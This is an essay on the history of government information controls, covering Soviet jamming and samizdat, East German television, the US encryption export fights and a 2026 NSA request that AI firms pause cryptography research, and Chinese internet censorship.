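Jamming held audiences down. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station in Munich, broadcast to the Soviet Union in Russian and other local languages, concentrating on news that Soviet media left out. Audience figures from the Hoover Institution show its weekly reach rising from about 7 per cent in 1980 to about 10 per cent in 1985 and staying there until jamming ended in November 1988. Its reach then rose dramatically, making it the most popular Western station in 1989 and 1990. Interest in foreign news was probably growing as Soviet politics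 opened up, but that cannot easily explain the jump, because the BBC, whose Russian service the Soviets had stopped jamming in early 1987, stayed between 5 and 10 per cent. West Germany's Deutsche Welle, which was still on the jamming list in 1986, fell to about 2 per cent by 1990, which suggests that the end of jamming helped a station only if people wanted to listen to it.

### When governments jammed and when they stopped

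The Soviet Union began large-scale jamming of foreign broadcasts in 1948, early in the Cold War. It did not jam VOA and the BBC from 1963 to 1968 or from 1973 to 1980, when relations with the West were better, but it jammed Radio Liberty throughout. It resumed jamming VOA and the BBC in August 1968, as Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its reforms, and in August 1980, as strikes spread through Poland. Relations with the West had already been bad for eight months before the 1980 decision, since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so they do not fully explain the dates. The timing suggests that Soviet leaders were more worried about unrest spreading from their allies than about the West's general hostility.

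The Soviet Union began its final retreat from jamming by changing which stations it jammed. In September 1986, Ligachev and Chebrikov proposed to stop jamming VOA and the BBC, which at least tried to sound impartial, and to use the spare equipment for "higher-quality and reliable jamming" of Radio Liberty and three other stations. *Jamming Elsewhere* reported in 1987 that two transmitters formerly used against VOA were now jamming other American services. While Western delegations were protesting against jamming at talks in Vienna, the Soviets also offered to stop jamming VOA in exchange for access to American AM radio, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank.

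Jamming of VOA's broadcasts to Poland, which had begun under martial law in 1981, stopped on January 1, 1988. Engineers had traced the noise to transmitters in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stop Jamming Voice of America Broadcasts to Poland*. That November the Soviets also stopped jamming Radio Liberty. An American engineer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stop Jamming Radio Liberty 1st Time in 38 Years* estimated that they had shut down 2,000 to 2,500 jamming devices. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria continued to jam Radio Free Europe, Radio Liberty's sister station for Eastern Europe. NTIA dates the end of jamming across the bloc to December 1989, after most of the bloc's governments had fallen.

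### Typewriters and photocopiers

People who could not publish legally made their own copies, known as samizdat (Russian for "self-publishing"). A typist with carbon paper could make several copies at once, and readers might retype the text and pass it on. The best-known Soviet example, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, reported on arrests and trials from 1968 until the early 1980s, except for more than a year when the KGB forced it to stop.

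The police could trace such texts to a particular typewriter, because each machine's letters have small peculiarities. Sergo Mikoyan, a Soviet historian and the son of a senior minister, recalls in *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (2001) that offices and shops had to give the KGB a sample page from every typewriter they had. At his institute in Moscow, the KGB traced an illegal socialist journal to a machine belonging to the director's secretary, who had let her son-in-law use it. The journal had run to only a few dozen copies, but five or six young people went to jail for a year and the secretary lost her job.

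Photocopiers worried the KGB more because they were so fast, but it could not stop research institutes and other state bodies from importing them, so from the early 1960s it imposed special procedures for their use. To copy an article for the magazine he edited, Mikoyan needed written permission from the institute's director or deputy director. The rules slowed legitimate research, but staff often got round them. People bribed the printing section to copy philosophy and the songs of Vladimir Vysotsky, and when the director forbade this, the bribes went up. Mikoyan knew of no case in which his institute's copiers were used to reproduce a politically dangerous text. *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes a similar arrangement at a Moscow newspaper, where six copiers stood in a back office and an official inspected each document. Staff got into the locked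 room after hours to copy things for themselves.

Romania went furthest in controlling private machines. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reports that a decree requiring all citizens to register their typewriters with the police took effect on April 28, 1983, with the stated purpose of stopping anti-communist leaflets. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Human rights in Romania* (1989) dates the decree to October 1985, but Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) already listed new restrictions on typewriters that April, so the earlier date is more credible. Owners also needed police authorisation, as did anyone buying or inheriting a machine, and lending one was illegal. The émigré magazine *The Eighth Hungarian Tribe* (1983) reports that an 84-year-old widow was jailed for three months over an old machine in her attic, but the magazine was fiercely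 hostile to the regime, so the story may be unreliable.

The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950), an unevaluated intelligence report, describes an earlier Romanian order to register typewriters and duplicating machines so that the authorities could confiscate those of people they did not trust. Romania's 1983 decree may have escalated this policy or revived a rule that officials had stopped enforcing.

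A register could not list a machine that its owner had hidden. In May 1983, soon after the decree took effect, police in Bucharest arrested Radu Filipescu, a 26-year-old electronics worker, and found printing equipment and about 2,000 leaflets at his home. He had put many others through letter boxes, calling on people to gather and demand the removal of President Nicolae Ceaușescu. Amnesty International's *Romania* (1987) records that police caught him delivering leaflets and that a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, of which he served almost three. Prison sentences like his probably deterred more people than the register did. Controls on AI chips also restrict devices, but they usually target companies and foreign states rather than people in the country that imposes them.

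Foreign radio could make copying unnecessary, because one broadcast could carry a single letter to a whole country. Dragos Oloieru, a former teacher who had lost his job, wrote letters of complaint to organisations abroad, and in November 1981 a foreign station read one out. Police arrested him within weeks, and he died in 1985 while serving an eight-year sentence.

### What West German television did to East Germans

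Western governments paid for broadcasts to the bloc because they believed uncensored news would weaken communist rule. East Germany is an unusually good place to test this belief, because most of its people could watch West German television in their own language but some lived out of range.

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used a state institute's survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. Terrain and distance cut off most of the Dresden district in the south-east from West German signals. In that district, 64 per cent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the seven other districts surveyed.

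Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who already disliked the regime might have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller instead used the place where people lived as an "instrument", something that changes viewing but should not affect opinions in any other way:

effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

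The survey measured support for the East German regime by agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 4. Among those who answered, about 98 per cent outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32 per cent in Dresden. If support was 0.14 points higher outside Dresden, dividing by the 0.66 difference in viewing gives an estimated effect of about 0.2 points. This estimate applies to people who watched if they had reception and did not if they lacked it.

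| Statement | Viewers minus non-viewers | Estimate using reception | The same, with personal characteristics held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am convinced of the Leninist/Marxist worldview" | −0.08 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| "I feel closely attached to East Germany" | −0.01 | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| Political power is exercised in line with my views | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.19 |

Watching West German television apparently made young East Germans slightly more supportive of their regime, by at most about a quarter of a step on the scale used to measure support. Kern and Hainmueller think the main reason was escapism, since television also raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They suggest that online entertainment could help autocrats in the same way.

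The design compares one district with seven others, so anything else peculiar to Dresden could produce the same result. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden resembled the other districts in living conditions and in its votes in 1946. They also got a positive effect when they replaced Dresden with 167 respondents to a 1984 survey from Greifswald, a northern town with poor reception. Applications to emigrate add some support. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had about 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, while those with full or partial reception had 2.8. This comparison avoids the differences between districts, but it covers only 16 counties.

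The East German regime became more tolerant of Western television over time. In 1961 its youth squads tore down roof antennas that pointed west, but the campaigns were so unpopular that it soon dropped them. By the 1980s some state housing companies were paying for shared antennas. When postal officials wanted to remove an illegal satellite dish in the town of Weissenberg, the mayor and local party officials objected that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate, though these local officials had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The Politburo legalised almost all private dishes in August 1988.

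A year later, West German news was harming the regime. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula 2019) combines 17,551 ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys in 1989 with daily records of West German news coverage. It compares areas with and without West German reception as the news changed. When state television hid or falsified the news, most importantly about the thousands of people fleeing the country, respondents who could watch West German coverage strongly disapproved of the state's coverage.

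The two studies are compatible because Kern and Hainmueller measured support for the regime in a quiet winter, while Gläßel and Paula measured approval of state media during a crisis. Viewers' habits had also changed. Before the crisis, 67 per cent of East Germans gave entertainment and relaxation as a reason for watching television and 46 per cent gave information, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. By the end of 1989 the figure for information had risen to 77 per cent. The channels people had watched for entertainment could now expose a lie about something they urgently wanted to know. At the ruling party's emergency congress that December, recorded in *Außerordentlicher Parteitag der SED/PDS*, the party admitted that the gap between its media and daily life had spurred the protest movement, although it was also blaming the leaders it had just removed.

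### Did the controls fail, or did governments give them up?

Many scholars think information leaking past state controls helped bring the Soviet bloc down. Kern and Hainmueller quote one who held that Western messages made democracy in East Germany "unavoidable", whatever its leaders did. Mikoyan argues that the Soviet Union educated its people well but feared what they might then think, and that this contradiction contributed to its collapse. The historian Gerd Horten denies that East Germany's controls were ever tight. In *Don't Need No Thought Control*, he describes a party that often had to give in to popular demand, even over its own media.

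Leaks in the controls are unlikely to explain the bloc's collapse on their own, since Western radio was already getting through in 1959 and the bloc lasted another thirty years. Soviet leaders were still planning better jamming in 1986, and they ended it two years later as part of Mikhail Gorbachev's wider political opening. Radio Liberty's audience surged after that decision. Copying stayed small as long as the KGB was prepared to jail people over a few dozen copies. If the aim was to stop forbidden ideas from reaching a mass public or helping people to organise, the Soviet controls worked fairly well for decades. The clearest exception is East German television, where the government retreated when its citizens would not put up with enforcement.

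Romania does not fit either explanation. It stopped jamming in 1963 but kept its controls on typewriters, which the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada still listed as a limit on free expression in October 1989. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* says that samizdat was weaker there than in other communist countries and attributes this to the severity of the political police. Romanians still overthrew and executed Ceaușescu in December 1989. Many of them had learned from foreign radio that his forces were shooting protesters in Timișoara.

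## Encryption in the United States

Soviet police could trace an illegal leaflet to a typewriter and confiscate it. The US government had less to seize with strong encryption, because encryption is a method that a programmer can implement after reading about it in a journal. The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages, but the Constitution protects publication and US software companies wanted to sell abroad.

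Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s both sides needed the same secret key and a safe way to share it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle proposed public-key encryption, in which the recipient publishes one key for scrambling and keeps a different one secret for unscrambling. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method, RSA, the next year. The recipient multiplies two primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes the product *n* with a second number *a*. The private key is a number *x* chosen so that *ax* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). The sender raises the message to the power *a*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. The recipient raises that number to the power *x* and divides by *n*, which leaves the message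 as the remainder. With *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *a* = 3 and *x* = 7, the message 4 becomes 31, and 31 turns back into 4. An eavesdropper who can split *n* into its primes can work out *x*. Splitting 33 is easy, but Landau called splitting a random number of a hundred digits essentially infeasible in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, an article from the early 1980s.

### Pressure on academic cryptographers

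The National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones, had dominated cryptography for nearly thirty years. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society to warn that papers at its coming symposium might break the arms export law. He gave only his home address, and the NSA denied any part in the letter. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped mailing out the RSA paper. The society held the symposium anyway, and professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would support the presenters. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, records that the government took no action. The RSA paper appeared in a journal in February 1978.

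Patent law gave officials a stronger power. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, without giving a reason or an end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

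The NSA then tried to influence cryptography research by funding it. In 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, told Adleman that it could not fund the cryptographic part of his grant. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, telephoned him to offer NSA money instead, which raised the question of whether the agency would classify the results. The NSF did fund Adleman that December, but required him to withhold any potentially classifiable result for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a change.

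Inman had also publicly called for talks with universities, and the NSA signaled that it might ask Congress for power to review papers before publication. Its legal position was weak. A Justice Department memorandum had concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. A study group of academics and one NSA lawyer rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA and remain free to ignore the reply. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review and suggested that the NSA "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

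By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Review was manageable because a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year. It gave the NSA an early look at new work, but the most important ideas were already public. According to Wallerstein, the agency worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through.

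### Encryption as a munition

The government had firmer control over products. Encryption counted as a munition, so a company needed a licence to export it, though Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. A State Department official, quoted in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), justified the export controls by saying that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the United States. The rules also covered technical data. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes officials applying them to scientific meetings inside the country, because a foreigner in the audience could take the data home.

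In 1992 the government agreed to give quick approval to mass-market software with keys of no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. Netscape, the leading browser company, therefore made a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used borrowed computers to find one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

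Software companies fought the rules because foreign customers could see they were getting the weaker product. The companies forecast tens of billions of dollars in lost sales, but they had a reason to estimate high. The growth of foreign supply is better evidence. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which were strong. By then American licences could no longer keep encryption from a determined foreign buyer, although they still affected what encryption was built into ordinary software.

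### PGP and the investigation of its author

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program that gave strong encryption to people who would not have bought it. He hurried the release because a Senate bill called on makers of communications equipment to give the government access to readable messages. Other people posted PGP on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. The company that held the patent on RSA, an encryption method PGP used, complained that he had no right to use it. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether he had exported a munition without a licence.

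Oddly, the export rules let printed source code, the text programmers write, leave the country freely but required a licence for the same text on a floppy disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. The investigation was a clear escalation because it applied the export rules to an individual programmer, and three years of legal danger may have deterred others. But it could not withdraw the copies of PGP already in circulation, and a developer who publishes an AI model's weights cannot withdraw them either.

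### The Clipper chip

Other officials accepted that strong encryption would spread and wanted a built-in way to read it. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced what it called "a voluntary program" for telephone security (quoted in ACM, 1994). Telephones with the new Clipper chip would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key, using a method that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip would also have a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip would send the key for that call, scrambled so that only someone with the permanent key could recover it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the permanent key and listen to the call.

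In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the Clipper chip's wiretap access. Each call had to include a block of data that let investigators recover its encryption key. The receiving chip accepted any block that passed a 16-bit check, and there are only 65,536 possible 16-bit values. A caller could generate random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. Surveillance targets could then have used the government's own strong encryption for conversations that investigators could not decrypt.

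Blaze's trick cannot have been the only reason Clipper failed, because a longer check would have made it impractical. Civil liberties groups objected to the government holding the keys, and much of the computer industry objected to a secret encryption method that worked only in special hardware. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and neither did criminals, who could use PGP for free. AT&T built the first Clipper telephones, and the government was their main buyer. Officials could have overcome the lack of demand by banning other encryption, but they had promised not to require Clipper, and Congress was unlikely to pass a ban.

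The administration next used the export rules as an incentive. From the end of 1996, it let companies sell 56-bit products abroad for two years if they promised to develop key recovery systems. The National Academies had recommended relaxing export controls gradually earlier that year. Few companies wanted key recovery for its own sake, but the concession gave them time to keep lobbying.

### Bernstein and code as speech

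Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court in 1995. The rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which reduce an input of any length to a short, fixed-length output. Bernstein had written Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages that turned any suitable hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department had told him that he needed a licence to export the program and the academic paper describing it, though it later withdrew its claim over the paper.

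The government argued that it was regulating what source code does, and that a program differs from a recipe because it can control a machine directly. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected this by two votes to one in May 1999. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, the majority held, much as economists use graphs, and text does not lose its constitutional protection because it is also useful. A rule that makes scientists ask permission to publish must then have strict limits, and these rules had almost none:

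- Officials could refuse any export that they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.
- They had 90 days to decide, but could stop the clock by referring an application to the President.
- An applicant whom they refused could not go to court.

The dissenting judge thought that most use of source code is conduct, because people usually exchange it to make computers work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that computers run. That omission matters for the later dispute over whether model weights are speech.

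Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned within days that it was "a huge 'if'" whether the ruling would remain the law. That September the appeals court withdrew the ruling for a rehearing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place. Bernstein revised his complaint in 2002, but a judge dismissed it the next year because the government was not threatening to prosecute him. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in April 2000 that source code is protected speech, but the Supreme Court never decided the question.

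### The retreat of 2000

The White House announced the change in September 1999, while Bernstein's victory still stood, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries after a single technical review. People who published source code openly no longer needed a license and only had to tell the government where they had put it.

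The government changed the rules partly because of the threat from the courts, but it was also about to lose in Congress, where a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to free encryption exports. The sponsors' main argument was commercial. Online shopping was growing, and foreign companies were selling strong encryption products while American companies still had to apply for export licences. Civil liberties groups had opposed the controls since the 1970s with little effect. They had more success once large companies wanted the same thing, somewhat as opponents of press licensing in England had when they gained commercial support in 1695.

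### Did the state lose?

The government is usually said to have lost the "crypto wars," and it did if its aim was to stop the public from ever having strong encryption. But the State Department's stated aim was to keep foreign communications readable, and delay served that aim. More than twenty years passed between the invention of RSA and the free export of products using it. Most web traffic remained unencrypted for years after that. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that encrypted pages first made up half of those its users loaded around the beginning of 2017. Export controls explain only part of this slow adoption, since encrypting a website also took its owner money and effort.

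The delay also harmed Americans. Many websites continued to support export-grade keys long after they needed to. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using such a key and then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of encrypted websites, including the NSA's, were vulnerable at first.

The NSA also gained access to encrypted communications without anyone's consent. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describe a programme that cost about $250 million a year and worked partly by influencing the design of commercial products. An official standard for generating the random numbers on which keys depend probably contained an NSA back door, and the US standards agency withdrew the standard in 2014. Covert access was in use long before the state's defeat in 2000. The CIA and West German intelligence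 secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970 and sold rigged machines to governments for decades. Covert access became more important when the open controls ended, but how much it made up for them is secret, so nobody outside the agencies can say how much the state lost.

### Britain and the European Union ask for access

When Apple and the large messaging services began encrypting users' data by default, governments returned to open demands, now directed at those companies. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. British law forbids a company to reveal such an order, but the press learned of it within weeks. Apple refused to build a way in, withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain that February, and challenged the order before a tribunal.

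American officials objected on behalf of American users, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had backed down. By October, newspapers were reporting a second order, limited to British users. Britain had failed to get access to the backups of users worldwide, but new British customers could no longer choose encryption that kept Apple from reading their backups, and police can ask Apple for any data it can read.

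The European Union has found it harder to agree on a demand. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse, including in encrypted conversations. Cryptographers and the messaging company Signal replied that scanning messages before they are encrypted defeats the purpose of encryption. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt encrypted services. Germany declined to support compulsory scanning in October 2025, and the next month the member states agreed on a version without it, which they then had to negotiate with the Parliament in 2026. The Commission had also promised a "technology roadmap" for 2026 on giving police access to encrypted data. The proposal failed because elected governments disagreed, and no court had to rule on it.

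### The NSA asks AI companies to stop

In 2026 AI revived the NSA's old worry about research. On July 28 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model had found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was good because the world was already replacing RSA and similar methods with post-quantum encryption, which should withstand quantum computers.

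*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government in private talks, which began that summer, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies did not publish these findings. The NSA asked them to pause this research. It also wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, but *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who said that all three had. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

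On December 2 the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were training or equipping their models with stronger safeguards against helping to develop new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

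It does cite Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, who the day before had responded to the calls for restraint. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports keeping a dangerous discovery confidential while people repair the affected systems, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is much older than the company. Landau also pointed out in the 1980s that restricting American researchers would not stop foreign ones.

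The NSA's proposals have precedents from the same period. According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA is considering a right to see significant findings first, security clearances for people doing sensitive work, and limits on what customers can ask commercial models to do. The first of these resembles the voluntary review of 1981, which left researchers free to work and then to publish. Clearances and a pause would go further, because they would restrict who may do research and whether it happens at all. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding.

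The NSA has a stronger case for secrecy than it had in 1977. Rivest and his colleagues had invented a better form of encryption, and keeping it secret would mainly have preserved the agency's ability to read other people's messages. The companies have found flaws in encryption that people already use, and a thief or a foreign government could exploit a published flaw before anyone replaced the encryption. This time the NSA is also pressing the public to adopt stronger encryption. But secrecy still prevents outsiders from checking the findings. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can test a complete attack by running it, but that experts must examine subtler results closely, even when a computer has verified the proof.

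The agency also faces a more cooperative group of researchers. In 1977 it worried about academics, who build careers by publishing and whose universities were willing to back them. It can now approach three companies that control who uses their most capable models. Pausing codebreaking work costs these companies few sales, whereas the export rules of the 1990s hurt companies' sales, and they have other reasons to want the government's goodwill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

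Three companies can keep a secret more easily than a profession can, but the joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the work. The pause therefore has to last until vulnerable systems have new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027. The US government's 2022 plan had allowed until 2035.

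## The internet in China

In March 2000, President Bill Clinton said that China's attempt to control the internet was "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". China then had roughly 10 million internet users. By the end of 2024 it had about 1.1 billion, and the Communist Party still kept most of them from reading foreign news and removed most online discussion of protest.

The Chinese Communist Party had an advantage over the Soviet jammers because the state owned the cables. China got a full internet connection in 1994, and a February 1996 order required all traffic with foreign networks to pass through the telecommunications ministry's gateways. This let officials filter foreign websites at a few points, and they gained that power when well under a million people in China were online.

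### Four layers of control

The filter at the border, known as the Great Firewall, has operated since 2003. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that, during an experiment in Beijing that began in 2015, the filter blocked 161 of the world's 1,000 most visited websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook, and 9 of the 20 leading news sites. Selective filtering lets a government block sites without disconnecting the whole country.

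A border filter can't block what Chinese people write to each other on Chinese websites, so the state made the websites responsible for it. Under rules issued in September 2000, a commercial site needs a licence, a non-commercial one must register, and both must keep forbidden content off their pages. The state can fine or close a site that doesn't, and some sites employ up to 1,000 censors each. The state later placed political limits on AI models too.

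China's arrangement with its internet platforms resembles the English crown's bargain with the Stationers' Company, since private firms pay for the policing and the state protects their market. China blocked Twitter and Facebook in 2009, and the Chinese company Sina launched its microblog service, Weibo, the same year. But the stationers had their own reasons to hunt for secret presses, while a platform gains from lively discussion, so the Chinese state relies more on threats than the crown did.

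The third layer ties each account to a person. Beijing's city government ordered microblog users to register under their real names in December 2011, and a 2017 national law extended the requirement to most posting and messaging services. Other users may see only a nickname, but the company and the police can find out who wrote a post. In September 2013 China's highest court made being identified more dangerous by ruling that a defamatory falsehood could bring up to three years in prison if 500 people reposted it or 5,000 viewed it. In July 2025 the state introduced its own online identity service, which is formally voluntary.

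Finally, officials write posts themselves while posing as ordinary citizens.

### Which posts the censors delete

Platform censors in the early 2010s mostly read posts by hand and took up to a day to remove them, so researchers could copy posts first and check later which had disappeared. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts used this method on 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

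Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts overall. A topic's political sensitivity predicted removal less than one might expect. Censors removed 24 per cent of posts on topics that the researchers had rated highly sensitive beforehand, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, compared with 16 or 17 per cent on the other topics.

Deletion depended much more on the event behind a discussion. King and colleagues found 87 sudden surges of posts and traced each to an event. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or crowd, a person who had organised one before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. In surges about these events, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. The share did not rise in surges about government policy or other news.

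They then compared posts that supported the state with posts that criticised it. Censors deleted about 80 per cent of both kinds in three cases with collective action potential, and about 10 per cent of both on three policy topics, including the one-child policy. They left up a blogger's post that called the government of Yulin city shameless and said its officials all had mistresses. After a man set off bombs in Fuzhou in a dispute over demolished housing, censors removed a post that condemned him and praised the government's compensation rules. They also heavily censored a false rumour that salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds to the shops. The exceptions to this pattern were pornography and criticism of censors, which censors removed all the time.

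This method could not detect posts that websites blocked before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 websites between April and July 2013. In the main design, each account submitted one post about a protest-related event and one about a policy. One of the two, chosen at random, supported the government, and the other criticised it. Writing about a protest-related event raised the probability of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made almost no difference.

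The researchers also built a website in China, which they never opened to the public, and asked their software supplier how to satisfy the government. The supplier offered many ways to hold back posts, by keyword, user or time of day, and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The state evidently left the choice of method to the companies. Of the 100 established sites, 66 held some posts for automatic review. Review caught 40 per cent of all submitted posts, and 63 per cent of those, about a quarter of all submissions, never appeared. The software was crude and held slightly more posts that favoured the government than posts that criticised it, and human censors had to correct its mistakes.

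Neither study shows that criticism was safe, because the researchers did not measure arrests, threats or the resulting self-censorship. In 2013 they said these were probably their most important omissions. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a later journal article, compares their explanation with a rival one, that the party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The Yulin post fits both explanations, because insults to a city government hardly threaten the national leadership. But censors also left up a post accusing the party of breaking its promise of democracy, which is harder to explain under the rival view. All the data predate the court ruling of September 2013, and censors may have become less tolerant since.

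### Officials posing as citizens

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released the emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) examines 43,757 posts from those emails that people had written on the government's behalf and reported to the office. Staff of more than 200 government agencies had written nearly all of them, and the researchers found no sign that they were paid per post. Most journalists and scholars had believed that the state paid such writers 50 Chinese cents a post to argue with its critics.

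The writers hardly ever argued, and a random sample of 200 posts contained no argument with critics. About 80 per cent of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for China's revolutionary martyrs. The posts came in bursts. Within hours of alerting its writers to a riot in Xinjiang, the office reported hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from events that could lead to protest, but they could not measure how many people the posts distracted.

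Their estimate for the whole country is well known and less secure. It took four steps:

1. The emails contained 30,215 posts from a single year. The researchers had found 1,031 accounts in the district that appeared to exist only for propaganda, and the emails mentioned 202 of them. Multiplying 30,215 by 1,031/202 gave about 154,000 posts.
2. Dividing by the district's internet users gave 0.531 posts per user.
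3. Applying that rate to the surrounding province, Jiangxi, gave 10.65 million posts.
4. Scaling up from the province to China's 618 million internet users gave 448 million posts a year.

The third and fourth steps use different counts of Jiangxi's internet users. The researchers used about 20 million to scale up to the province, but 14.7 million to scale up from it. Using the same count in both steps would give a total of about 328 million. They also write that the government fabricated one in every 178 posts on commercial sites. But by their own figures, those sites carried 212 million of the fabricated posts among some 80 billion posts, or about one in 380.

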